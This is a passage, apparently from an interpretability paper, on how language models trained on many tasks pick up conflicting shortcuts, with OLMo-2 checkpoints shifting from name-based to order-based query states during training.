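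Each network also learned only one task, whereas a language model is trained on many tasks with conflicting shortcuts. For example, the first item in a list may be the right answer in one kind of text and irrelevant in another. In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, the query state changed during training from reflecting names to reflecting order of mention. Varied training data could have caused that change, but testing this would require training otherwise identical language models on texts that differ only in how well names or positions predict the answer.
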